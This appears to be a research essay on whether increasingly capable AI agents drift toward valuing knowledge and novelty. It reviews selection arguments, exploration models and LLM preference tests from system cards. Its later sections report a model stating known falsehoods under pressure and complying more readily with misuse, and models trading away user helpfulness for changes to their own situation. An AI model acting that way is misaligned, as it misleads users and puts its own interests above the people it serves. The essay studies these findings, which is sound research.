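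Carlsmith also suggests that competition may make ordinary agents somewhat more like the locusts, by favoring those that start to value useful things for their own sake. This part of the argument comes closest to supporting the crowding-out hypothesis. Such agents may have an advantage because an agent that simply wants power doesn't have to keep checking whether power still serves its other goals. But this advantage might be small, and the useful things include weapons and territory as well as knowledge.

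### Rivals, agreements and inheritance

Selection between agents requires more than one agent. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* discusses a possible world with a single highest decision-maker, called a singleton. A singleton could be a very powerful machine, or it could arise if all advanced cultures arrived at the same values or if a moral code spread by favouring those who follow it. Without competition, a singleton could keep whatever values it happened to have. It could devote a tenth of its growth to friendship indefinitely, or it could devote everything to mathematics.

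The 2026 essay argues in reply that even a singleton must stay intelligent, because it has to watch for threats, repair itself and control its descendants. That is probably true, but it gives the singleton only a practical reason to stay intelligent. Competition inside the singleton is a more serious problem. Its departments or copies might compete for resources, and those that cared most about their own growth might gradually take over. The singleton could also meet a more competitive civilisation from elsewhere, though Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that there are none within reach.

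Several agents could also agree to limit competition. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, holds that the goals and habits that prevail among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or weapons that favour defence so much that a community can ignore its rivals. If each has a 40% chance of arising when the previous ones have failed, and competition is certain to decide the future without any of them, then the chance that competition decides the future is at least about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

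Assadi's historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win conflicts with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Competition spread a way of life that most people would probably not have chosen. Greater capability here meant more food per acre, and there is little reason to think farming spread because farmers valued knowledge.

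Goals also have to pass from one generation to the next. Exact copying strengthens selection in one way, because a goal that helps a machine spread will spread with it. But it also prevents new goals from appearing, so if all the machines start with the same goals, there are no differences for selection to act on. Competition would change their values only if they made copying errors, if they deliberately changed their descendants, or if their developers had given them different goals to begin with.

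Competition can also preserve a variety of agents. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge points out that many kinds of plankton coexist even though they compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Hanson's frontier lacks this effect because the only way to stay on it is to be fast.

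Millidge also argues that competition produced many of the values that people fear it will destroy. Friendship and love help agents cooperate, anger leads them to punish cheats, and curiosity leads animals to explore. Cooperative values are an advantage only under certain conditions, such as roughly equal power and repeated dealings between agents that remember each other. If one AI system became stronger than all the others combined, it would need friends much less. Competition might preserve something like friendship where these conditions hold, but an agent that is friendly only while it benefits does not value friends for their own sake.

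### Growth without curiosity

The growth example doesn't depend on what the slower lineage spends its money on. If it spends a tenth of its growth on astronomy that never makes it richer, it ends up with the same 12% as if it had spent the money on friends. Research that pays for itself is different, because a lineage that does none will also fall behind. Suppose three lineages start equal and differ only in how much research they do:

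| Lineage | Growth per period | Share after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Does research only while it pays | 2% | 87% |
| Keeps going after that, for love of knowledge | 1.8% | 12% |
| Does no research | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Selection removes the ignorant lineage fastest, so an observer would see knowledge becoming more common. But selection also disadvantages the lineage that values knowledge most. That lineage could keep up by postponing research that doesn't help it compete, just as other lineages could postpone art.

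The same is true of achievement. Selection favours competence and efficiency where they help an agent grow, but it works against agents that prefer to do things the hard way, such as climbing a mountain when they could take a helicopter.

Curiosity is more likely to survive competition when nobody can tell which research will be useful. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages. Under such uncertainty, a lineage of agents that learned for pleasure could make discoveries that a rival would miss if it pursued only research it expected to use. This advantage would shrink if more capable agents became better at predicting which discoveries would be useful.

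Carlsmith thinks that even locusts would probably have to be highly intelligent, because they would need to build spaceships and solve new problems faster than their rivals. But he grants that a simple replicator could sometimes win, as viruses sometimes kill people. One of his listeners suggested that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to release a mindless blight in each new galaxy. The superintelligence would then have won the competition, but most of the universe would be occupied by something with no knowledge.

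The need for new knowledge may also run out. Hanson assumes that his colonists' technology has stopped changing, which he considers plausible once they know the laws of physics well and have explored a very wide range of designs. More research would not help them travel faster, so a colony that spent resources on an observatory for its own sake would fall behind, as would one that spent them on a cathedral.

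## Mathematical models of how much a capable agent explores

Knowledge is useful to an agent with almost any goal. For simple worlds, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out precisely how much effort an agent should spend on getting it. In their models, capability mostly means intelligence, or drawing good conclusions from what the agent has seen. The agent's final values stay fixed, so the models can show how much a capable agent would explore, but not whether it would come to enjoy exploring.

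### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it chooses. Suppose a farmer's usual seed yields 60 tonnes a year. A new seed is equally likely to yield 100 tonnes or nothing, and one season's trial would show which. Without a trial, the farmer keeps the usual seed, because the new one yields only 50 tonnes on average. A farmer who knew the answer would expect 80 tonnes a year, the average of 100 (if the new seed works) and 60 (if it doesn't), so the value of the information is 20 tonnes a year.

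The information is therefore worth 20 tonnes in every later season, while running the trial loses 10 tonnes that season. The trial is a net gain if at least one more season follows and a net loss in the last season before retirement, however curious the farmer is. After one trial there is nothing left to find out, and facts that could never change what the farmer plants add nothing to the harvest.

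Trying the new seed in order to learn about it is exploring. Planting the best seed known so far is exploiting.

### Two slot machines

The usual model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) traces it to 1933 work on medical trials. A doctor has several treatments, doesn't know which is best, and wants to heal as many patients as possible while finding out.

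Take two machines that pay out with chances 0.7 and 0.5. The agent doesn't know these chances and can learn them only by playing. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that any learner that does well whatever the chances happen to be must, in the long run, play the worse machine at least about *N* times:

*N* = ln(*T*) / *d*

Here *T* is the total number of tries and *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast the results from one machine show that it differs from the other:

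*d* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

The worse machine has a 0.5 chance of paying and a 0.5 chance of not paying, while the better machine's chances are 0.7 and 0.3.

The logarithm comes from the need to rule out bad luck. After a poor run, a machine that pays 70% of the time could look like one that pays 50%. The chance that it looks this bad after *N* tries is at most e^(−0.087*N*), which is about 1 in 10,000 after 106 tries and about 1 in a million after 158. An agent with more tries ahead of it has more to lose from a mistake, so it needs to be more certain, but this takes only a little more testing.

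| Total tries | Tries on the worse machine | Share of all tries | Payoffs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 106 | 1% | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 158 | 0.016% | 32 |
| 100,000,000 | 211 | 0.0002% | 42 |

The agent never stops testing completely, but testing takes up a smaller and smaller share of its time.

Some good learners look as if they enjoy novelty. One family of rules gives each machine a score and always plays the machine with the highest:

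score = *m* + √(ln(*t*) / 2*n*)

Here *m* is the machine's average payoff so far, *n* is how many times the agent has played it, and *t* is the number of tries so far on all machines. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliarity. At the 10,000th try, it is 0.68 for a machine the agent has played 10 times and 0.07 for one it has played 1,000 times. The bonus is there only because an unfamiliar machine might pay better, although an observer would see an agent drawn to whatever it knows least about.

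By contrast, an agent that cared only about finding out which machine is better should make about 49% of its tries on the worse machine, according to a formula from Kaufmann and Garivier. It would need at least 214 tries on average to be right 99% of the time, and after that it would have no reason to play either machine again.

### Short lives, changing worlds and new options

These results assume that the chances never change, that there are few machines, and that the agent plays for a long time. If *T* is 100, the formula gives 53 tries on the worse machine, more than an agent would average by tossing a coin each time. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that people often misread the bound as a limit on performance at every stage, when it applies only after any sensible learner would almost certainly have found the best machine.

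*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) describes what happens before then. The agent first plays all the machines about equally because it can't tell them apart. Differences then begin to show, and testing slows to a logarithmic rate only in the last phase. With many machines, an agent may never reach that phase, so it would explore heavily all its life even if it cared only about payoffs.

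An agent also keeps exploring if the world keeps changing. Suppose someone reassigns the two chances at random every 10,000 tries and tells the agent each time. The agent has to start again after each change, so over a million tries it makes about 10,600 tests instead of 158, and the share of tries spent on tests stays at about 1% forever. If the chances are reassigned every 1,000 tries, the share is about 8%, though the formula is less reliable over such short periods. An agent that had to notice the changes itself would need to test more.

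New options have a similar effect. For any strategy, there is some set of *K* machines on which its expected loss over *T* tries is at least √(*KT*)/20 payoffs, if *K* is at most *T*. With two machines and a million tries, this is 71 payoffs, a negligible share. But if there is one machine for every hundred tries, the minimum loss is 0.5% of the number of tries, no matter how long the agent plays. This doesn't prove that the agent will keep exploring, because it could also lose by settling for a mediocre machine and ignoring the rest.

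Impatience, by contrast, reduces exploration. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every world that a computer could simulate, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that even AIXI explores too little to be sure of finding the best way to act. It gives present rewards more weight than future ones, so exploring is often not worthwhile for it.

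In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter built simplified versions of AIXI and put them in a maze of 100 tiles with a hidden dispenser that paid out 75% of the time. The agents had largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze, one agent settled beside a poor dispenser without having found a better one. These agents could plan only six steps ahead, so some of this behavior came from short-sightedness that a more capable agent would not share.

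Leike and Hutter also describe BayesExp, a version of AIXI that switches to pure exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. This corrects the fault, and the share of time it spends exploring still falls towards zero.

### A reward for compressing what it has seen

Designers can also build agents that want knowledge for its own sake. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes rewarding an agent each time it finds a shorter way to describe everything it has observed:

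*r* = *C*(*p*_old, *h*) − *C*(*p*_new, *h*)

Here *r* is the curiosity reward, *h* is the full record of what the agent has seen and done, *p*_old and *p*_new are its methods of compressing that record before and after it learns something, and *C* is the number of bits the compressed record takes up. Suppose a list of sunrise times takes up 1,000 bits. If the agent discovers a yearly pattern that cuts the list to 400 bits, it receives a reward of 600. If it then refines the pattern and saves another 20 bits, it receives 20. When it can find no further savings, it receives nothing.

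This agent soon loses interest in a dark room, where it can predict everything. It also loses interest in static on a screen, which is always new but contains no pattern to find. An agent with a simpler kind of curiosity, which rewards it whenever its predictions fail, will watch the static forever because the static stays unpredictable.

Schmidhuber adds the curiosity reward to the agent's external reward. As the agent learns about its world, the curiosity reward shrinks and the external reward increasingly determines the agent's behavior.

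An agent also has to judge in advance which subjects it can still learn from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, proved that expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, and found the same trend in experiments on three simple systems that can each run any program. A curious agent should therefore drop a subject fairly soon after progress stops. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber hope to build systems that keep inventing new problems for themselves and so never run out of subjects.

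### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) goes further and removes the outside reward. The agent needs no teacher to set it tasks, because learning about its world is its only goal. In the version that works best, its utility at each step is

*u* = *H*(before) − *H*(after), where *H* = −(*w*₁ log₂ *w*₁ + *w*₂ log₂ *w*₂ + …)

Each *w* is the probability that the agent gives to one hypothesis about the world. *H* is entropy, which measures the agent's uncertainty in bits, and "before" and "after" refer to its latest observation. If the agent knows only that a dispenser is on one of 100 tiles, its uncertainty is 6.6 bits, and that is the most information it can gain in its lifetime, however capable it is.

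Aslanides and colleagues tested this agent too. When the dispenser's position was the only thing it didn't know, it found the dispenser and then wandered at random, since no action was better than any other. When it also had to learn the layout of the maze, it came across the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. After 440 steps it had seen over 90% of the maze and was still learning a little from tiles it had already visited.

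Two other versions reward the agent for seeing things it thought unlikely. They work well in a predictable world, but they can get stuck on a source of random signals, just as an agent that seeks out its own mistakes gets stuck on static. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that the uncertainty-reducing version doesn't treat noise as information. This agent also avoids traps it could never escape, since it couldn't learn much in one, which is instrumental convergence with knowledge as the final goal.

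These agents value only knowledge, whether they are weak or strong, because their designers gave them that goal at the start. They therefore have no other values for knowledge to crowd out.

### Epistemic value in active inference

Active inference, a theory of how brains and other agents choose actions, combines both kinds of value. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes information gain in this theory as an intrinsic objective. The agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, *G*, for which *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives this formula:

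*G*(*π*) = −E[ln *P*(*o*)] − E[*D*(*Q*(*s* | *o*, *π*) ‖ *Q*(*s* | *π*))]

- *π* is a plan, *o* is what the agent would observe if it followed the plan, and *s* is the hidden state of the world;
- *P*(*o*) expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities, so that it gives outcomes it likes a high *P*;
- *Q*(*s* | *π*) is what the agent would believe about the hidden state before the observation, and *Q*(*s* | *o*, *π*) what it would believe afterwards;
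- *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here measuring how far the observation would change those beliefs;
- E is the average over the observations the agent expects.

The first term covers getting what the agent prefers. The second is its epistemic value.

Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual road, for which the average of ln *P*(*o*) is −0.2, or a slower one, for which it is −0.6. The slower road passes a side street that is equally likely to be open or closed. Seeing which it is would add ln 2, or about 0.69, of epistemic value. *G* is therefore lower for the slower road (−0.09) than for the usual one (0.2), so the robot goes to look. It would do so even on its last delivery, when it could never use the information, so knowledge is a final value in this formula.

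Once the robot knows about the side street, the epistemic value is zero, so the robot takes the usual road. Tripling the strength of its preferences would keep it on the usual road from the start (0.6 against 1.11). The theory doesn't specify how strong the preferences should be, so it doesn't determine how much an agent should give up for knowledge.

According to *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, these agents typically start in a new setting by mostly exploring, until they have resolved enough uncertainty for the epistemic value of their plans to fall.

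### Yudkowsky on boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "In Praise of Boredom" (2009; reposted with a summary on the forum LessWrong by MinibearRex, 2013) that an ideal explorer would not share the human taste for novelty. People want a steady supply of new things to learn. They don't get bored with breathing or thinking, but they do get bored with playing the same level of a video game, even if the pixels change colour. Exploring helped our ancestors, and evolution made us enjoy it for its own sake.

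A paperclip maker, by contrast, would search less as the improvements got smaller, and would repeat the best method it had found without tiring of it. An alien civilisation without our kind of boredom might replay the most exciting level of the best game it had found forever.

The slot machine example supports this. An agent that picks a machine at random on 5% of its tries is a crude substitute for one with a constant taste for variety. Over a million tries, it plays the worse machine about 25,000 times and loses 5,000 payoffs, while a good learner loses about 32. The loss is still less than 1% of its total, so a taste for variety can be wasteful and yet reduce the total only slightly. A person would also look for a third machine instead of returning to one they knew to be worse.

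The best objection comes from Schmidhuber. An ideal explorer calculates the value of every piece of information, but real agents have limited computing power and may get rewards only rarely. Schmidhuber argues that curiosity is so widely useful to such agents that designers should build it in, so the agents don't have to spend time discovering its usefulness. He grants that curiosity can sometimes do harm.

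More computing power would not remove the problem, because the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With ten possible actions at each step, a billion times as much computing power lets the agent look only nine steps further. Even very capable agents will therefore need shortcuts, and curiosity is a good one.

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that humans may have come to seek information for its own sake, through evolution or development, because doing so is so basic to long-term reward, and that boredom became a sign that there is nothing to learn from an activity. In *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues argue that an adaptive organism should value information independently of immediate reward. But such an organism can still want information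 only because it leads to later rewards.

I think the objection refutes the claim that a highly capable agent would have no use for built-in curiosity. It doesn't show that this curiosity would grow with capability, or that an agent with it would care less about anything else.

### Whether more capable agents would seek more novelty

When the options are fixed, better learners explore less. If an agent could extract twice as much evidence from each try, it would need to test the worse slot machine only 53 times in 10,000 tries, instead of 106. But more capable agents also have more to explore. Astronomers with a telescope can answer some questions about the sky and discover many others, and a civilisation that can reach other planets has more places to look. Exploration could take up a growing share of a capable agent's time if new options appeared faster than the agent could assess them.

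The supply of things to learn can matter more than how much an agent values learning. Suppose an agent can spend each day on comfort, which is always worth 1 unit, or on study. The first day of study yields 8 bits of knowledge, and each further day yields half as much as the one before. If the agent values each bit at 1 unit, it studies for three days, then chooses comfort every day after that. If it values each bit at 100 units, it studies for ten days, only a week longer. But if every day of study yielded 8 bits, because each answer raised a new question, the agent would study forever at either valuation.

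The models therefore give little reason to expect drift towards novelty as a final value, but they do suggest how to test for it. Researchers could put agents of increasing capability in a world that never changes and offers no new options, and let each one learn nearly everything about it. By then, an agent that explores to serve its other goals should have almost stopped exploring. An agent that values knowledge for its own sake should have almost stopped too, if it has anything else to do. If the more capable agents kept trying new things at a steady or rising rate, the value of information could not explain this, and a growing taste for novelty would be a serious possibility.

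## Tests of what AI models prefer as they become more capable

Researchers can give weaker and stronger models the same questions and tasks and see whether the answers shift towards knowledge and achievement. Capability in these tests means intelligence, which researchers approximate by a model's size, by whether its developer trained it to reason step by step before answering, or by how recent it is.

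Researchers use three main methods to test what a model prefers. They give it questionnaires about what it agrees with, study records of real conversations to see which values it expresses at work, and make it choose between tasks. These methods can give different results for the same model, such as curiosity in one test and dutifulness in another.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires written for people work poorly for language models. The models have probably seen them in training, and an item such as "I am talkative" hardly applies to software. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, built a replacement from 104 real requests for advice or opinions, half addressed to chatbots and half to a Reddit forum or a newspaper advice column. A language model wrote five answers to each. Then 681 people rated how close the answers were to their own thoughts (about 46 people per answer)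 and filled in the 21-portrait questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. If people who scored high on a value tended to agree with an answer, the researchers took agreement with that answer as a sign of the value.

In early 2025, they had 44 models rate the same answers and centred the scores, as Schwartz recommends for people. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on achievement, power and tradition. The table compares the smallest and largest models in four families, with size in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

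| Family | Size | Achievement | Benevolence | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 405 | −0.05 to −0.31 | −0.01 to 0.84 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 14 | −0.10 to −0.43 | 0.19 to 0.68 | −0.39 to 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 to 14 | 0.01 to −0.28 | 0.14 to 0.72 | 0.39 to 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 to 27 | −0.01 to −0.30 | 0.05 to 0.36 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

In all four model families, the largest model scored lower on achievement and higher on benevolence than the smallest, the opposite of what the crowding-out hypothesis predicts. Self-direction, which includes curiosity, was higher in the largest model in three of the four families.

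Training a model to reason had a similar effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, its benevolence score rose from 0.65 to 0.95, its self-direction score rose from 0.40 to 0.71, and its achievement score fell from −0.33 to −0.48. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, also scored higher than V3 on benevolence and self-direction and lower on achievement. If curiosity displaced concern for other people, benevolence should not have risen along with self-direction.

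However, the largest models may just be expressing more clearly the same values that their developers gave to the smaller ones, in which case the trend with size is not a change of values. Small models tend to give much the same rating to every answer, which puts all their centred scores near zero. A larger model that can tell the answers apart will have more extreme scores in both directions, even if both models lean the same way. In the Qwen2.5 family, the variance between the ten scores was 0.002 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.249 for the one with 14 billion.

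The scales are also unreliable. Ten values and 520 answers give 5,200 possible links between an answer and a value. Of these, 549 passed the threshold that Han and colleagues used, but more than 200 would have passed by chance alone. Some of the results are odd. Agreeing with advice that a lonely person get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues counts as a sign of achievement and of low benevolence. When the researchers told the model GPT-4o to value achievement, its achievement score rose by 0.19, but its self-direction score rose by 0.63. Telling it to value benevolence raised its benevolence score by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08.

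### How the profile changes with the test

If a questionnaire measures something stable, other ways of asking should give the same results. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 35 model set-ups with 5,144 situations, including the 104 from Value Portrait. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote its own answer. Software then estimated which of Schwartz's values each result expressed.

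Across the models, conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the written answers. For the 17 set-ups with complete data, the order of the ten values in a model's ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the order in its choices, but only 0.43 with the order in its written answers. Scores from a standard 40-item questionnaire had almost no correlation with the values in the written answers (0.04).

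The top two values of the model GLM-4.7 depended on how they were measured. They were stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its writing. A researcher who had only the written answers would conclude that achievement was one of the model's main values.

The models' preferences between particular responses were fairly steady. In the median set-up, a model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. In all 17 set-ups that met the study's standards for this comparison, the model also preferred its own written answer to the alternatives by a wide margin. It was harder to identify the values behind these preferences, because five automatic methods of labelling the written answers often gave different results. One found no value in nearly half of the answers, while another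 found several in almost every one.

So a small difference between two models in a single questionnaire is weak evidence that their values differ. Value Portrait found that benevolence rises consistently with model size, which is better evidence, but it still comes from one test format.

### Values expressed in real conversations

A second approach is to observe models in use. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 conversations between people and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in February 2025. About nine in ten were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 conversations in which the answer required judgement rather than mainly facts. Another copy of Claude then listed the values that seemed to guide each reply, and human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

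The researchers identified 3,307 values and grouped them into five broad kinds: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. More than half the times Claude expressed a value, it was a practical or epistemic one. The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

Knowledge and competence may dominate here because people mostly come to an assistant for help with writing, planning and analysis. A recording of a plumber at work would also show plenty of thoroughness and little of the plumber's love of music. Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to Claude's role in cognitive tasks, and they found that its values changed with the subject. Requests for relationship advice brought out "healthy boundaries", disputed historical events brought out "historical accuracy", and questions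 about the ethics of technology brought out "human agency".

A change in the mix of tasks could also create a false trend, just as a growing share of scientific books can make the word "data" more common in a corpus. If a better model attracts more programmers, practical and epistemic values will make up a larger share of the values it expresses, even if it behaves as before in each kind of conversation. To compare two generations of models fairly, researchers would have to give both the same requests.

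Huang and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of conversations with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got very similar results. The difference in capability between the models is small, so this is weak evidence about the long run. Like word counts and survey answers, the labels can't distinguish final values from instrumental ones.

### Choices between tasks

Choices between two options come closest to measuring how much a model values each, because taking one means giving up the other. Anthropic has published such tests for successive Claude models in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

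An early test of model preferences appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. The company showed the model pairs of tasks, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and gave each task an Elo rating, as used in chess. A task gained points each time the model picked it, and gained more when the other task was highly rated. Options for opting out, such as "Do nothing", marked the neutral point.

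Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model in May 2025, had its strongest preference against harmful tasks. It ranked 87.2% of them below doing nothing, compared with only 7.9% of tasks with a good effect on the world. It liked tasks that let it choose what to do, and it weakly preferred easier tasks to harder ones. It showed no consistent preference between science and the humanities, or between recalling knowledge and creating something. These results gave no sign that it had a special love of knowledge or difficulty.

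Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reported different results eleven months later. The company used 3,600 tasks. It modelled 3,170 of them on what people ask Claude to do, and the other 430 covered unusual cases, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model pick its own subject. Each model chose between pairs of tasks over 50 rounds, organised like a Swiss chess tournament. A separate language model scored every task on seven qualities, including helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty and agency (how much freedom the task leaves). Anthropic then checked which qualities tasks with high Elo ratings tended to have.

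Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. The link with difficulty appeared to grow stronger in more capable models. It was strongest in Mythos Preview among the four models tested (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview). Only Mythos Preview had a statistically significant preference for agency.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis in any of these tests, and some details strengthen it. Mythos Preview's favourite tasks included inventing languages and worlds. Inventing a language lost much of its appeal when Anthropic reduced the language to a simple vocabulary list. Inventing new music, mathematics or ecosystems was as attractive as inventing languages. The model was evidently drawn to novelty and complexity, whatever the subject.

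The company also changed the wording of the question. Asking which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging gave rankings close to the original (correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 across most of the wordings), but asking which was most helpful gave a ranking that correlated with the model's preferences at only 0.48. When Mythos Preview had to choose between designing a cheap water filter and designing an artwork about an animal's sensory world, it called the filter more useful but chose the artwork because it was captivating. Tasks similar to both had been among Opus 4's favourites.

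That looks as if curiosity mattered more to the model than usefulness. On other occasions, though, the model turned down practical tasks because good solutions already existed, for instance from the World Health Organization. Another guide to water filters would add very little, so an agent that cares about usefulness as much as ever could also make some of these choices. And a correlation of 0.48 for one model doesn't show a trend, because the card gives no such figure for earlier models.

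### Whether the liking for hard tasks keeps rising

Across the 3,600 real tasks, difficulty correlated at 0.76 with novelty and at 0.83 with complexity, so a model that preferred novel tasks would also seem to prefer difficult ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 introduced a measure that addresses this problem, called the "preference slope". The company wrote groups of tasks that differ in only one quality and compared each version with a fixed set of reference tasks. The slope is how much more often the model picks a task for each extra unit of that quality.

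| Model | Date of card | Hard tasks | Invention or freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Weak preference for easier ones | Liked tasks with a free choice |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Strongest link with difficulty of the four models tested | Only one of the four with a clear liking for agency |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Steepest slope of any model tested, slightly above Mythos Preview | The more invention, the better |
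| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Slight liking, a little less clear than in Mythos 5 | The more invention, the better |

The preference for difficult tasks did not rise steadily. It seems to have grown a great deal between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, hardly changed between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and fallen in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most capable model at the time. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic tested alongside Mythos 5, had a preference that rose less with difficulty than Mythos 5's did, and its favourite tasks were urgent debugging, rigorous mathematics and technical explanation. Opus 5's preferences were broadly similar to those of Mythos 5 and 5.1.

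Even the first jump is uncertain, because the test changed along with the models. Opus 4 chose among invented tasks at three levels of difficulty, while Mythos Preview chose among tasks modelled on real use. Comparing the two can be misleading. For example, a significant preference for agency seemed to be new in Mythos Preview in the later test, but Opus 4 had already shown a clear preference for tasks with a free choice in the earlier one.

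Every model in the June tests also chose the hardest tasks less often than fairly hard ones, and Mythos 5.1 avoided the hardest tasks more than Mythos 5 did. This pattern suggests that stronger models could seem to prefer harder tasks without any change in values, because difficulty, as Bradford argues, is relative to the agent. If models always preferred tasks at which they would succeed about 70% of the time, a weak model might choose tasks at level 4 on a fixed scale from 0 to 10, and a stronger one tasks at level 7. The stronger model would seem to like difficulty more, although both want the same amount of challenge. Researchers could test this explanation by grading tasks by each model's own success rate instead of on a single scale.

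The preference for invention is harder to explain in this way, because it had no such limit. The more a task called for inventing something new rather than retrieving known facts, the more often Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 chose it. They also preferred tasks that let them decide the outcome. Anthropic found little of either preference in the other models in its September comparison, although Mythos Preview had also shown the preference for invention in the June tests. If any epistemic value is growing with capability in these models, it is this preference for invention. But wanting to invent differs from wanting to learn, since a model that invents a language discovers nothing about the world.

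### Whether the weight on avoiding harm falls

A growing love of novelty crowds out other values only if it makes models give those values less weight. In these tests, the obvious candidate for losing weight this way is harmlessness.

The models' choices between tasks show no sign that other values weaken as capability grows. For every Claude model whose favourites these cards list, the lowest-rated tasks were requests to help with things like revenge, sabotage and harassment. Aversion to harm was the largest effect that all the models shared in both the June and the September comparisons. Mythos 5, whose preference for tasks rose most steeply with their difficulty, also had the strongest preference of any model tested for tasks that do good.

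Slopes alone can't show whether achievement is crowding out other values. Suppose each extra point of difficulty makes a model 2 percentage points more likely to pick a task, and each extra point of harm makes it 10 percentage points less likely. The model will then accept one point of harm in return for five points of difficulty. If the effect of difficulty rises to 3 percentage points, the model will accept the same harm for only 3.3 points of difficulty, even though its aversion to harm hasn't changed. Avoiding harm now matters less relative to difficulty, but it may matter as much as before relative to everything else. To find out, one has to offer the model a trade between avoiding harm and some third thing.

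Anthropic has tested models on trades of this kind for another purpose, to learn what they would give up for changes to their own situation, such as being able to end a conversation. Mythos Preview chose such a change over saving a user several hours of work 83% of the time, compared with 80% for Opus 4.6 and 45% for Sonnet 4.6. When the alternative was refusing to cause a minor harm, such as writing an insulting message, Mythos Preview chose the change only 12% of the time. The models tested ranged from 8% to 20%, with Mythos Preview in the middle.

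On a revised scale, in 4% of cases Mythos 5 accepted a change to its own situation that would ruin one person's day. Mythos 5.1 almost never accepted any harm worse than a brief annoyance. All the Claude models in that comparison behaved this way except Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively weak model. If greater capability were eroding the aversion to harm, the exception should have been one of the most capable models.

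The models up to Mythos Preview were increasingly willing to give up some helpfulness for a change to their situation, but Mythos 5 was notably less willing. The results also depend on how the question is worded. When it didn't mention Anthropic's model welfare team, Mythos Preview's figure fell from 83% to 59%.

Choosing between task descriptions is also different from refusing a real request. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and complied with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It was also less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. So avoiding harm and telling the truth may both have become somewhat less important to the model in practice. But its preference for difficult tasks had also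 weakened, and truthfulness is an epistemic value, which should grow stronger if the hypothesis is right.

### Whether models value knowledge as a means

The same trades include a test that the human evidence mostly lacks. Some of the changes would give the model knowledge, such as basic facts about itself or whether its advice had worked. When the change would apply to all copies of the model, Mythos 5 chose the basic facts over a gain in helpfulness 67% of the time, and chose learning whether its advice had helped 65% of the time. This looks like a strong desire for knowledge.

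Anthropic then removed every answer in which the model argued that the change would benefit users, whichever option it had picked. In the remaining answers, Mythos 5 chose each of these two kinds of knowledge 0% of the time. Its preference for hearing about harmful mistakes largely remained, but this may have more to do with preventing harm than with curiosity. This evidence suggests that Mythos 5 values knowledge about itself and its work almost entirely as a means of helping people.

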